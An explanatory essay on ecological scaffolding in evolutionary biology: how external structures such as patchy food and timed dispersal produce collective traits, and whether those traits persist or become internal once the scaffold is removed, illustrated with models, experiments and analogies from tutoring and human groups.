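# Whether collective traits persist after the external support that produced them is removed

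## Collectives, selection and ecological scaffolding

Evolutionary theorists call a group a *collective* and its members, such as the cells of an animal, the bees of a hive or the workers of a firm, *particles*. Some collectives hold together through their own workings. An animal's cells, for example, stick to one another, divide on a schedule and produce eggs. Other collectives act as units only because of something outside them. Bacteria in the same puddle share a fate because the puddle dries out for all of them at once. An outside structure like this is a *scaffold* if it brings about a collective trait that would otherwise be unlikely. If the puddles later run together, the trait may revert, or it may persist if the collective has by then come to maintain it by its own means, a process theorists call *endogenization*.

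The same question comes up outside biology. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, describe people whom ropes keep in a ticket queue, and employees whose bosses call them a team although one works for the pay and another for prestige. It is unclear how much order would remain without the ropes or the payroll. Similarly, the prompts and rewards that a developer supplies to a team of AI agents may be what holds the team together. The answer may differ across these cases, because cells copy themselves, firms mostly do not, and an AI model changes because a developer trains it. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) considered the chance of endogenization negligible for human groups bound by imposed rules, since each person gains by defecting from burdensome norms. But for people paired with AI devices, under a rule that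 passes the devices' contents to their children, Rainey expected dependence to grow until the rule became unnecessary. Anyone who applies a result from bacteria to people, firms or AI agents therefore has to show in each case that the two are alike.

### Selection at two levels

Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) set out the three conditions that natural selection requires, in a form that biologists still use. Individuals must differ in their traits (variation), those with different traits must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness). A population evolves for as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin pointed out that inheritance can be cultural instead of genetic. The individuals can also be populations, species or molecules instead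 of organisms, though Lewontin noted that there was almost no direct evidence at the time for selection on anything but individual organisms.

If particles and collectives both meet the conditions, selection among the particles can oppose selection among the collectives. One of Lewontin's examples is a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. In a fungus that carries both normal and mutant hereditary particles in its cytoplasm, the mutant particles suppress the normal ones and multiply. A fungus with only mutant particles dies. Selection among the particles therefore favours the mutant, but selection among the fungi opposes it, and the mixture persists.

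Free riding, familiar from cancer, is a conflict of this kind in which an individual benefits from a common good without helping to produce it. *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the extracellular matrix, the material that binds the cells of a body. Every cell benefits from the matrix, but a cell that makes none has more resources left for dividing. If such cells take over, the matrix disappears, and so does the body that depended on it.

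Despite these conflicts, particles have repeatedly formed collectives that became individuals themselves. Biologists call this an *evolutionary transition in individuality*. Genes joined into chromosomes, two simpler cells merged into the complex cell that animals and plants have, and some insects came to live in colonies that produce daughter colonies. Multicellular organisms evolved from single cells in at least twenty-five separate groups. After a transition, the collectives vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as wholes, so Lewontin's conditions apply to them directly.

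However, these three conditions are too easy to meet. The biologist George Williams remarked in 1966 that a herd of fast deer is also a fast herd. Fast herds lose fewer members to predators and leave more descendants, which are also fast, so herds satisfy all three conditions even though the herd as such contributes nothing. Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, uses this example to argue that mechanisms inside the collective must also produce the three conditions. This requirement makes it harder to explain how a transition starts, because the first collectives had no such mechanisms.

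### The circularity problem

The difficulty is clearest in reproduction. Even simple multicellular organisms reproduce in complicated ways, and biologists usually explain complicated traits by selection. But selection among collectives can only begin once collectives reproduce and their offspring resemble them. *Ecological scaffolding*, a page by Rainey's department at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a mutation that makes cells stick together. The resulting clump grows as its cells divide, but it cannot produce another clump. Explaining the origin of clump reproduction by selection among clumps would therefore be circular. The philosopher Ellen Clarke calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

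Sometimes a trait that single cells already have can take on a new function in a collective. Snowflake yeast grows in branching clusters, which reproduce by breaking apart with the help of a cell-death mechanism that the yeast had as single cells. Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019; journal version 2020), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, accept this route but ask what could happen where no suitable trait exists. They propose that the environment can supply what the collectives lack, which is called *ecological scaffolding*.

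In a hypothetical pond with reeds, bacteria need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there only by forming a mat around a reed. The gaps between reeds keep the mats apart. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat can settle on the vacant reed and start a new one. In effect, one mat has died and another has reproduced, even though the cells have not evolved a way to make mats reproduce. Rainey's group built a laboratory version of this pond, with glass vessels in place of reeds.

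### Cells on patches

The mathematical model strips the pond down further. It has a fixed number of patches, each with the same finite stock of food, and a single cell founds each patch. The cell's descendants eat, divide and die, with the average life of a cell as the unit of time. Let *y* be the food that remains and *x* the number of living cells, both as fractions of the initial stock. Then

dy/dt = −βxy

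dx/dt = (βy − 1)x

where β is the growth rate, the number of new cells that one cell produces in an average lifetime while food is plentiful. At first *y* is close to 1 and the population grows exponentially at the rate β − 1. As the food runs down, births slow. Once *y* has fallen to 1/β they only just replace deaths, and from then on the population shrinks, because nothing restocks the patch.

Cells disperse at time *T*, through wind, splashing water or a tide, and cannot move between patches at any other time. The model pools the living cells from all the patches, draws one at random for each patch in the next round, and places it alone on fresh food. A patch with many living cells at time *T* therefore founds many new patches, and an empty one founds none. Occasionally, a division produces a mutant that grows slightly faster or slower than its parent.

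Under these rules, patches meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. They are distinct, so they can vary, and dispersal amounts to reproduction. Because one cell starts each patch, a new patch resembles the one its founder came from. Black and colleagues call these properties "Darwinian-like" because the layout of the environment produces them, rather than the cells.

A small example shows what follows. Take a patch with enough food for a million divisions, a fast lineage with β = 1.8, which is where Black and colleagues started their simulations, and a slow lineage with β = 1.4. Solving the equations gives roughly these numbers of living cells:

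| Time, in cell lifetimes | Fast lineage alone on a patch | Slow lineage alone on a patch | One founder of each on the same patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,900 | 55 | 2,900 fast, 55 slow |
| 16.7 | 118,000 | 800 | 118,000 fast, 220 slow |
| 30 | 350 | 45,000 | 350 fast, fewer than 1 slow |

On a shared patch the slow lineage is always behind and has very probably died out by *T* = 30. On separate patches the outcome depends on when dispersal happens. At *T* = 10 both lineages are still growing, and the fast one would found about 98 of every 100 new patches. By *T* = 30 the fast lineage has long since run out of food and mostly starved, while the slow one is close to its peak and would found more than 99 of every 100. So slow growth can spread even though slow cells lose every direct contest, because each patch has a single founder, which makes such contests rare. Fast mutants arise within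 slow patches, but dispersal happens before they can become common.

In the full simulations, which add mutation, Black and colleagues ran the model fifty times at each of the two dispersal times, with two hundred rounds of dispersal per run. With *T* = 30, the average growth rate fell and the number of cells on a patch at dispersal rose. The change was gradual because a slow mutant starts out rare among faster neighbours. With *T* = 10, the growth rate rose until it reached the maximum of 2 that they had set. If dispersal coincides with the original lineage's peak, growth rate does not evolve. *T* matters only relative to how fast the cells use up their food.

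Black and colleagues avoid calling the slow cells cooperators and the fast mutants free riders, because these labels direct attention to the single cell and away from the actual causes, the spacing of food and the timing of dispersal. They also do not attribute any adaptation to the patch as a whole at this stage, because the suitable growth rate of its cells fully explains its success.

In a second version of the model, a dividing cell sometimes produces a helper, which eats but can neither divide nor disperse. When helpers contribute nothing, evolution reduces their production to zero. When they make other cells in their patch more likely to disperse, and dispersal is late, the chance that a division produces a helper settles at about 8 percent. Helpers do not spread when dispersal is early and the ceiling on growth is in place. The late-dispersal result resembles the division in animals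 between body cells and the cells that become eggs and sperm, and Black and colleagues regard it as arguably an early step toward endogenization. However, the formula they chose makes helpers very effective, since helpers equal in number to 1 percent of the initial food stock triple a patch's chance of supplying a founder. The simulation shows that selection can favour this division of labour under the scaffold, but not whether real cells would evolve such a useful helper.

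Then there is the question of where the patches come from. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) *Biological arrow of time* (2024)

 relays an objection from Watson and colleagues, who point out that scaffolding has to assume "fortuitous extrinsic conditions". On their reading the environment temporarily plays the part of the chicken, and the puzzle becomes one about the environment. That seems right as far as it goes, but it is a smaller puzzle: reeds and tidal pools exist for reasons that have nothing to do with selection among collectives, so the circle is broken all the same. The cost lies in the evidence. Black and colleagues think that suitable conditions are probably rare in nature, and suggest that this may be why transitions to multicellular life are rare. Bourrat and colleagues add that a scaffold is transient, which makes real cases hard to find. A hypothesis that predicts both rarity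 and missing traces is difficult to test against the history of life, and experiments have to carry much of the weight.

The model also assumes that each patch has exactly one founder and that dispersal happens in all patches at the same time. Black and colleagues report that both assumptions can be relaxed up to a point without losing the effects.

They write that the patches' Darwinian-like properties would "instantly disappear" if the patchy food and restricted dispersal were removed altogether. Slow growth would take a little longer to disappear. Bourrat explains that once cells can move between patches at any time, a mutant that divides faster has a better chance of reaching new food. Fast growers then spread through the population and may exhaust the patches everywhere. At the growth rates in the table, and with food still plentiful, the descendants of one fast cell among a million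 slow ones would equal the slow cells in number after about 35 cell lifetimes, little more than a single round of late dispersal. The slow cells have adapted to the patches but have not evolved anything that could replace the patches.

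## Temporary and permanent scaffolds

Biologists took the word *scaffold* from research on how adults teach children, where the adult's help is meant to be temporary. In later uses of the word, some scaffolds are permanent. A trait that lasts as long as its scaffold may therefore eventually persist without it, or may always depend on it.

### From tutoring to evolution

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) describes how an adult taught children aged three to five to build a wooden pyramid that was too hard for them alone. The tutor caught the child's interest, simplified the task, pointed out mistakes, kept frustration down and demonstrated solutions. Wood and colleagues called this scaffolding. As the child's skill grows, the tutor does less, which educational researchers later named *fading*. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and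 Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) treats fading as part of the definition of scaffolding. Pea calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence", because the person and the tool accomplish the task together.

The evidence for this kind of tutoring is weaker than its fame suggests. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues tested a rule under which the tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. They reported a very large benefit, but from only 32 children, eight for each of four teaching methods. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that the rule had no effect on what children could do alone afterwards. According to Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the repeat experiment involved 285 children, and those taught by the rule did no better than those who got demonstrations, spoken instructions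 or alternating high and low levels of help. Children may still learn from a tutor, but matching the help to their progress apparently does not make the learning last better.

By then the term had spread far beyond teaching. *Developing Scaffolds in Evolution, Culture, and Cognition* (Caporael, Griesemer and Wimsatt, 2014) collects essays that apply it to cells, brains, laboratories and institutions. In a review of the book, Halfmann explains that the editors count tools, teachers and lasting infrastructure, such as buildings and institutions, as scaffolds. Wimsatt's own chapter describes how standard machine parts supported further inventions in the nineteenth century. Nobody expected manufacturers to give up standard parts once they had learned to build machines, so fading was no longer part of the definition. A scaffold was now something that reduces the effort or resources a process needs.

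### Is a scaffold more than a cause?

Almost anything fits that description. Charbonneau, who also reviewed the book, complained that scaffolding seemed to cover "pretty much any interactive phenomena above physics and inorganic chemistry". On this view, "scaffold" is a suggestive metaphor for "cause", and calling a puddle or a payroll a scaffold does not explain anything.

Neto, Meynell and Jones (2023), in *Scaffolds and Scaffolding*, accept part of the complaint. They point out that, by the editors' standard, an automatic door scaffolds a customer's entry into a drug store. They reply with a narrower definition. A system's default is the outcome it would probably reach in its usual environment. A scaffold is a set of conditions, more or less independent of the system, that makes some other outcome more probable through continuing interaction with the system, which gains new capacities.

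This separates a scaffold from several things that resemble it:

- A mere cause can act once and be finished, like a snowball that breaks a bottle. A scaffold has to keep acting while the change is under way, and if it goes too early the system heads back to its default.
- A resource need not redirect anything. The food in the patch model would also feed bacteria in a well-mixed pond, but it would not favour slow growth there.
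- A component belongs to the system itself. An adult who walks a child across the road is a scaffold, but the child's own ability to read traffic signs is not.

Neto and Meynell (2022), in *Scaffold*, add that the parts have to fit together, as the poles and boards on a building site do.

The definition does exclude the snowball, but it depends heavily on the choice of default. For the bacteria, Neto and Meynell take the default to be evolution in a single unstructured population. Bacteria that have always lived on scattered grains of soil may never have been in such a population, and a biologist who regards patchiness as their normal condition could say that nothing is scaffolding them. Neto and colleagues do not offer their definition as a precise test, but a researcher who calls something a scaffold, rather than just a cause, has to say what would happen without it and which of its parts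 matter. Others can check both claims in a simulation or an experiment.

### Four fates

Under this definition, the new capacity may need support indefinitely, revert, or become internal to the system. An earlier, stricter definition by the philosopher Walter Veit required the trait to become internal and the scaffold to vanish or become part of the system. Neto and colleagues object that this would exclude the bacterial patches, the standard example in evolutionary biology, because nobody has shown that the cells' restraint ever becomes internal. Counting absorption of the scaffold separately gives four possible outcomes.

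In the simplest case, the trait persists after the scaffold is gone. A child who has crossed the road with an adult many times learns to watch the traffic and eventually crosses alone. Training wheels work in a similar way. Persistence is easy to test in such cases, by removing the support and watching what happens.

Traits often disappear once the support that produced them is removed. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout* (2025) draws on 87 randomized trials of educational programmes with later follow-up. Many effects in this field fade soon after a programme ends, and researchers have not reliably identified which programme features make the benefits last. Fadeout does not necessarily mean that pupils lose what they gained, because the trials compare pupils who took part with pupils who did not, and the difference also shrinks if the second group catches up. *A pilot meta-analysis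 of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* found larger effects in studies where the software's help never faded than in studies where it faded on a fixed schedule. However, those studies may have differed in other ways, and results measured with the help still in place do not show what would remain without it.

Some scaffolds are permanent. One chapter in Caporael and colleagues' book treats natural language and the internet's communication protocols as scaffolds for scientific knowledge, and no one plans to withdraw either. Pea observes that people cannot do many computer-based activities without the computer, and that it can be meaningless to ask whether they could. It may be impossible to test whether traits persist without such supports unless an accident removes them.

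A system can also absorb its scaffold. An adult may teach a child to say "Stop, look and listen" at the kerb, first supplying the words. Later the child repeats them alone, having absorbed part of the scaffold. A child doesn't absorb training wheels in this way. Biological cases are less clear. Griesemer's chapter in the same book treats the host cell as a scaffold for HIV, which reproduces through RNA-DNA hybrids that form inside the cell. During infection it is hard to say where the virus ends and its environment begins, or whether the virus has absorbed the cell or the cell has absorbed the virus.

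Groups of people can fall between these outcomes. Griesemer and Shavit describe groups that dissolve once members give up their ties, and unstable groups that survive because of outside support and a few well-connected members who link the subgroups. Neither source of stability is clearly the scaffold. In a third kind of group, which they call a community, recurring behaviour settles into roles that other relationships come to depend on. They suggest that the community can then absorb the support without any single member absorbing it. In their imagined settlement of hunters, gatherers, farmers and shamans, no migrant knows every role, so those who found a new settlement must include people of each kind who can work together as before. If the new settlement then grew into a similar society in different surroundings, that would be good evidence of absorption. Griesemer and Shavit present this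 as a rough sketch, without data.

Whether a scaffold is temporary or permanent also depends on whether one considers an individual or a population. Parents stop helping each child, but Pea notes that such practices have grown up over millennia, so the population has the help permanently. If one generation of parents withheld it, their children might not develop at all the skills that earlier generations kept after their own parents stopped helping.

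A trait can outlast its scaffold for a while without having become independent of it. Neto and colleagues point out that if a scaffold has eliminated every selfish type, cooperation should remain stable after the scaffold is removed until a selfish mutant appears. An observer who stopped watching before then would record that the trait had persisted.

### Altruism that still needs its scaffold

A simulation can give an estimate of how long such a period might last. In *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) modelled two types of microbe. Altruists take up food 2 percent more slowly than selfish cells, but they improve the surroundings in a way that lowers the death rate of every cell in the group. A cell divides when it has consumed one unit of food, so selfish cells always reproduce faster than their altruistic neighbours.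 Altruists can take over a mixed group only by *drift*, which is chance variation in which cells divide or die. Drift has the most effect when populations are small, as they are when food is scarce.

When a population received 50 units of food per generation, a lone altruist among selfish cells took over in about 4 of 100,000 trials. With 5 units, it took over in 4.4 percent of trials, close to the 5.8 percent for a mutant with no feeding disadvantage. A lone selfish cell among altruists took over in about 1.6 percent of trials at either food level.

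Jones and colleagues then supposed that one cell in a million mutates to the other type in each generation. The chance per generation that a whole population switches is

P(switch) = number of cells × mutation rate × P(one mutant takes over)

With 5 units of food, an altruist population holds about 100 cells and a selfish one only 16, because selfish cells do without the improved surroundings and die sooner. This gives

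altruist to selfish: 100 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.016 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶

selfish to altruist: 16 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.044 ≈ 0.7 × 10⁻⁶

so the switch to selfishness is about twice as likely as the reverse. With 50 units it is about 2,400 times as likely. The average waiting times that follow from these figures are:

| Food per generation | Altruist population turns selfish | Selfish population turns altruist |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 62,500 generations | about 150 million generations |
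| 5 units | 625,000 generations | about 1.4 million generations |

Scarcity thus lets altruism arise occasionally, but a single population still spends most of its time in the selfish state. Dividing the cells among patches does not change this. On a grid of 49 patches with 5 units of food each and no movement between them, the theory predicts about 16 altruist groups, and a simulation that started with none levelled off at 14.

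Migration between patches can favor either altruists or selfish cells, depending on the food supply. Suppose a quarter of a randomly chosen group migrates into another. If the migrants are altruists, about 25 cells join 16 selfish residents and take over the patch with probability 0.52. If the migrants are selfish, 4 cells join 100 altruists and take over with probability 0.07. With 50 units of food, altruist groups are still six times as large as selfish ones, but selection within the mixed group outweighs this advantage. Altruist migrants then take over with probability 0.03, and selfish migrants with probability 0.50.

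In simulations that began with only selfish cells, when food was scarce and cells migrated at random, altruists came to make up more than 95 percent of all cells in 28 to 47 of 100 runs, depending on how often cells migrated. When Jones and colleagues instead pooled all the cells from time to time and redistributed them at random, altruists reached that share in 46 to 63 of 100 runs. Many of the other runs may have been too short, since they lasted 20,000 generations and, at the rates above, 49 selfish groups would produce an altruist group about once every 29,000 generations. When food was plentiful, altruists always died out under both kinds of mixing, even when the simulation started with a whole altruist group. They could spread only if altruist groups alone could send out migrants, a condition Jones and colleagues consider somewhat artificial.

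Jones and colleagues credit drift with the spread of altruism, though they concede that one could call it selection, since altruist groups send out more migrants. Either way, altruism needs scarce food and mixing together, and they conclude that it stays vulnerable to the loss of either. The figures suggest that the speed of the loss would depend on which part goes:

- If food rose to 50 units while migration continued, one of 49 altruist groups would turn selfish after about 1,300 generations on average. Selfish migrants would then spread from patch to patch.
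- If migration stopped but food stayed scarce, groups would switch independently, and altruism would decline over hundreds of thousands of generations to about a third of the patches.
- If the patches merged, the cells would share 245 units of food in one large population, where drift is weak and a selfish mutant could spread through all of them.

Once altruists fill every patch, no selfish cells remain, so there is no selection for a defence against them. Jones and colleagues suggest that slow alternation between scarce and plentiful food might change this, because the plentiful periods would favour altruists with a smaller feeding disadvantage. The disadvantage might have to shrink a lot. In their study, altruism could spread by drift at 50 units of food if altruists fed 0.2 percent more slowly than selfish cells, a tenth of the original disadvantage. Even then, the cells would have become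 independent of only one part of the scaffold, because this result still relies on separate patches and migration between them.

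## What counts as a collective trait becoming internal

To say when a trait has become independent of its scaffold, theorists have defined endogenization exactly in two ways.

Bourrat's definition applies to the whole collective. The internal mechanisms that produce Lewontin's three conditions must also make the collective somewhat resilient to changes in its surroundings. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) defines endogenization for a single trait. A trait that evolved under the scaffold is endogenized if it is *evolutionarily stable* after the environment returns to its earlier settings, meaning that when nearly all individuals have the trait, mutants with a slightly different version cannot take over.

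The two definitions can disagree. In the model Doulcier and colleagues use, the collectives live on separate patches throughout, and only the amount of food per patch changes. A trait can therefore meet their definition but not Bourrat's, because the environment still keeps the collectives apart. Conversely, cave fish lose their eyes over many generations in the dark, but each fish remains as much an individual as its ancestors were. The definition for single traits is easier to apply because an experimenter doesn't first have to decide what an individual is.

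The word "endogenization" also has an older use. In *The strategy of endogenization in evolutionary biology*, Okasha (2018) uses it for the strategy of finding evolutionary explanations for things biologists used to take for granted, such as the hierarchy of genes, cells and organisms. Endogenization in this sense is a change in biological theory, whereas for Bourrat and for Doulcier and colleagues it is a change in a population.

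### Three grades, with deer

Bourrat distinguishes three grades of collective by what gives each Lewontin's three properties. The deer herd from Williams's remark can illustrate all three grades, although herds would have to evolve what the last row describes.

| Grade | Source of the three properties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Darwinian | An observer's choice of groups | A biologist draws circles on a map and calls the deer in each circle a herd |
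| Darwinian-like | The environment | Deer stay in herds only because grass grows in scattered patches |
| Darwinian | Mechanisms inside the collective | Deer keep their herd together and strangers out, wherever the grass grows |

Arbitrary groups can look surprisingly convincing. Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, considers measuring how far groups have become individuals by the share of selection that acts between them:

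share = between-group selection / (within-group selection + between-group selection)

Imagine a population in which taller giraffes reach more leaves and have more offspring. If a biologist divides them, on paper only, into a tall group and a short group, with no differences in height within either, there is no within-group selection. The share of selection that acts between groups is then 1, and the groups appear to be perfect individuals. If the biologist instead assigns the same giraffes to large groups at random, the share falls close to 0, though the giraffes haven't changed. Clarke therefore trusts the measure only where some real mechanism gives the groups their capacity for selection.

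### Is a transition complete without endogenization?

Bourrat argues that it is not. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A collective is an individual in the evolutionary sense if it can take part in natural selection in its own right. It must therefore meet Lewontin's three conditions.
2. As the deer herds show, these conditions are too easy to meet, so something more must separate real individuals from arbitrary groups.
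3. A mechanism in the environment may not be enough. Patches of grass can hold herds together, but a fast herd still succeeds only because each deer in it is fast.
4. An individual must also withstand some change in its surroundings. If only the environment maintains the collectives, a small change may leave no collectives at all.
5. So a transition is complete only once the mechanisms are inside the collective.

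Clarke (2013), in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, agrees that individuals need mechanisms, and describes two kinds. A *policing mechanism* limits selection among the parts of a collective. Growth from a single cell does this by making the parts nearly identical. A *demarcation mechanism*, such as a cell wall that prevents mixing, maintains or increases selection between collectives. In a footnote, Clarke stays neutral on whether these mechanisms must be inside the individual. Early in a transition, mechanisms in the environment may be enough, provided they are stable enough for their effect to be heritable. By that standard, the bacterial patches of Black and colleagues might already contain individuals, with the single founder as the policing mechanism and the gaps between patches as the demarcation mechanism.

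The deer are not a good argument against Clarke's position, because Bourrat concedes that the herds have no policing mechanism, so Clarke would not count them as individuals either. Bourrat answers that the environment could supply policing as well, for instance by letting only one founder reach each patch. But Bourrat also accepts that the success of the bacterial patches is more than a by-product of what each cell would do alone, since the cells affect one another through the food they share, so for the bacteria the argument against Clarke depends on resilience.

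Bourrat replies that an external mechanism could hardly stay stable unless the collectives had some control over it, in which case it would be partly internal. This seems hasty, because tides and seasons were regular long before animals existed, and no collective controls them. However, a collective that needs tides can live only where they occur.

*Biological Individuality Is Not Necessarily an Intrinsic Property* (Unwin Holzapfel, 2024) defends Clarke's footnote with an experiment by Brockhurst and colleagues. Some of their bacteria cooperated by making a polymer that held a mat together at the surface of a liquid, where there was oxygen. Others, the cheats, lived in the mat without making any. The experimenters repeatedly discarded 99.9 percent of the population and moved the rest to fresh liquid. Cooperators were most common when this happened at intermediate intervals. If it happened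 too often, the mat never became dense enough for cooperation to be beneficial, and if it happened too rarely, cheats arose by mutation and overran the mat. Unwin Holzapfel argues that this culling acts as external policing, because the few survivors that refound the mat differ little from one another. That reading is fair, but the experiment also illustrates Bourrat's worry, since changing the timing is enough to bring the cheats back.

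Clarke's position is not entirely settled. In 2016 Clarke wrote that individuality "ought to be intrinsic to the unit in question", because it would otherwise depend on the environment and on luck. Unwin Holzapfel points out that this is in tension with the footnote, and accepts that two physically identical mats could differ in individuality if they lived in different places.

Much of this dispute depends on what the concept is for. Clarke wants to tell biologists which units to count when they predict how selection will act. As long as the disasters recur on schedule, counting mats may work well, wherever the policing comes from. To predict what happens when the disasters stop, a biologist also needs to know which mechanisms would stop with them. In *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Prieto goes further and rejects the assumption that only individuals can be units of selection. If Prieto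 is right, Darwinian-like collectives could evolve by selection without being individuals, and Bourrat's argument would concern only what it takes to be an individual.

### How much resilience is enough

No collective can survive every disturbance. Bourrat notes that even animals may partly revert to single-celled life, as one hypothesis about cancer proposes. Radiation can cause cancer, and there is evidence that some cancerous cells become normal again in healthy tissue. Bourrat therefore treats individuality as a matter of degree, with no threshold. Individuality increases with the range of disturbances a collective can survive.

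Clarke also treats evolutionary individuality as a matter of degree. *Ellen Clarke, The Units of Life* (Dupré 2026), a review of Clarke's recent book, discusses Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah that probably grew from a single tree. As its parts lose their connecting roots and diverge genetically, they slowly become separate evolutionary individuals. Clarke holds that biologists decide how much error they can tolerate when counting individuals. Dupré objects that counting achieves little if the answer depends on such a choice.

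A trait can be internal without being self-sufficient. An animal's immune system is part of the animal, but Unwin Holzapfel notes that it relies on resident microbes to work properly. A claim that a trait has become internal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which change the trait is supposed to survive. For example, a mat might keep its cooperators when the food supply changes but lose them when the disasters stop.

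### Inertia, plasticity and genetic assimilation

A trait can also persist because nothing has had time to replace it, as when cooperation lasts only until the first selfish mutant appears. In one of Bourrat's simulated settings, populations would need more than 30,000 generations to return to fast growth after the scaffold was removed, longer than the simulation ran.

A *plastic* response is an individual's response to its circumstances that involves no genetic change. Skin, for example, tans in the sun and fades in winter. People may form an orderly queue whenever someone puts out ropes, and crowd the counter when the ropes are gone. The ability to respond persists, so the trait returns as soon as the trigger does, without further selection. An observer who sees the queue only on days with ropes could easily mistake it for a habit.

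Selection can turn a response to an environmental trigger into a trait that appears without the trigger. The geneticist Conrad Waddington called this *genetic assimilation* and demonstrated it in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953). He kept fruit-fly pupae, a little less than a day old, at 40°C for four hours. About 40 percent of the adults had a gap in a small vein that crosses the wing, or lacked the vein entirely. He bred from the affected flies in one line and from the unaffected flies in another, and heated the pupae again in each generation. The defect became more common in the first line and rarer in the second.

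Waddington also raised some pupae from the first line without heat. By about the fourteenth generation, a few of these flies had the defect too. Breeding from them eventually produced lines in which nearly all flies had it at ordinary temperatures. Waddington proposed that the original flies already differed in genes that affect the vein, but that these differences were visible only under heat. In his account, selection brought the genes together until the defect appeared without heat.

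Genetic assimilation concerns how a trait develops in an individual, while endogenization concerns whether a population keeps it. Waddington's flies had two supports, the heat and an experimenter who chose the parents. Waddington showed that the defect could develop without the heat, but not that it would remain common if the flies chose their own mates. The cells in Black and colleagues' patches inherit slow growth and need no trigger for it, but the trait still disappears once the patches are gone.

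An endogenized trait can also vary in its expression. In the model of Doulcier and colleagues, the trait that survives makes a particle divide when it is alone on a patch and leave when other particles are present. The other particles trigger the response, so it continues as long as there are collectives.

### A fair test of removal

To test whether a trait has become internal, the experimenter first has to define removal, because a trait could survive one kind of removal and not another. Black and colleagues consider a world without patches or limits on dispersal. Bourrat lets cells move between patches whenever they divide, though the food still comes in patches. Doulcier and colleagues keep the patches and restore the original amount of food.

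The test also needs a control population that has lived under the final conditions all along. If this population develops the trait too, the trait's presence after removal is not evidence of the scaffold's effect. Bourrat's simulations include such a control, and it evolved close to the fastest possible growth at every setting. When other populations still grew slowly after the scaffold was removed, their history must have been the cause. A second control, kept under the scaffold throughout, also helps because a trait may decline for reasons unrelated to the removal.

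Reversion then needs enough time and variation to happen. Suppose that it has the same small chance of happening in every generation, and takes τ generations on average. The probability of seeing no reversion in *t* generations is

P(no reversion) = e^(−t/τ)

In Jones and colleagues' model, an altruist population with plentiful food takes 62,500 generations on average to turn selfish. An experiment of 1,000 generations would miss the change about 98 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of seeing it would require about 187,000 generations, or about 1,900 in each of 100 separate populations.

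Introducing invaders is usually quicker than waiting for mutants. One invader is rarely enough, because most new types die out by chance even when selection favours them. In the same model, a single selfish cell took over an altruist population in only 1.6 percent of trials, so an experimenter would need nearly 190 separate attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one takeover. The invader's growth rate also matters, because Bourrat's surviving collectives resist mutants that grow slightly faster but collapse if a single mutation produces a very fast grower. In a firm or a team, newcomers who never worked under the old rules could serve as the invaders.

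Doulcier and colleagues distinguish three grades of stability that such a test could reveal:

- An ecologically unstable trait disappears within one or a few generations, or gives way to variants that the population already contains.
- An evolutionarily unstable trait lasts longer, but a succession of new mutants eventually replaces it. Altruism in Jones and colleagues' isolated populations with plentiful food belongs here.
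- An evolutionarily stable trait withstands small mutations, so that mutants slightly different from the residents do not replace them.

A short experiment can reveal ecological instability. To tell the other two grades apart, the experimenter has to expose the trait to new mutants, either by waiting a long time for them to arise or by introducing them deliberately.

Reversion is also hard to interpret. Doulcier and colleagues point out that a trait may revert because the scaffold was removed too soon, in which case keeping the same scaffold for longer could make the trait stable. Or the original environment may have only one stable outcome, and then no amount of extra time would help. They suggest testing for this by trying many settings and looking for a qualitative change in how the population evolves.

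## Two models of traits that survive removal of the scaffold

A trait can stay stable after its scaffold is removed only if the original environment has a second stable outcome that the population could not reach unaided. Two models describe how this might work. In Bourrat's model, slow-growing cells stay slow after they can move between patches again. In Doulcier and colleagues' model, particles keep a rule for when to leave a patch after the patches return to their original size.

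### Two peaks and a valley

Biologists often picture selection as a *fitness landscape*, in which position represents the value of a trait and height represents long-term reproductive success. If mutations have small effects, a population climbs the slope it is on and stops at the top, even if another peak is higher. The low ground between two peaks is a *fitness valley*. A peak's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a population climbs to that peak, so the bottom of the valley is the border between the two basins.

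Bourrat and colleagues give the example of a patch with two kinds of food. Any cell can use the first kind, but only cells that act together can use the second, which allows faster growth. Cells that are halfway through the switch do worse than cells that never began it, so a population of independent cells stays where it is. Independent and collective living are thus two fitness peaks with a valley between them. If a scaffold flattens the first peak for a while, the population either climbs the second peak or dies out. If it has climbed far enough by the time the first peak returns, it has crossed the valley and does not go back. The population stays changed even though the environment has returned to its original state, and this dependence on past conditions is called *hysteresis*.

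Hysteresis also occurs without evolution. *Emergence of alternative states in a synthetic human gut microbial community* describes three species of gut bacteria in a vessel with a steady inflow of fresh medium. In simulations, a small change in the inflow rate, across a threshold between 0.039 and 0.040 vessel volumes per hour, switches the community from one mixture of species to another. The old mixture does not return when the old rate is restored, and the experimenters reproduced this in the laboratory. All the species in this community were present from the start, whereas a population that has to evolve to reach a second peak must also wait for mutations.

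No valley is completely impassable, because a lineage occasionally collects all the necessary mutations before it dies out. Esser and Kraut (2025), in *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment*, calculate how long this takes in a large population where the conditions alternate. If every intermediate type is unfit in every phase, the waiting time is proportional to

1 / (Kμᴸ)

where K is the approximate population size, μ the probability of a mutation at each birth and L the number of mutations needed. For a million cells and a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000, this gives about 100 cell lifetimes for two mutations and about a million for three, apart from a factor that depends on birth and death rates. So one more step can turn a short delay into a practical barrier.

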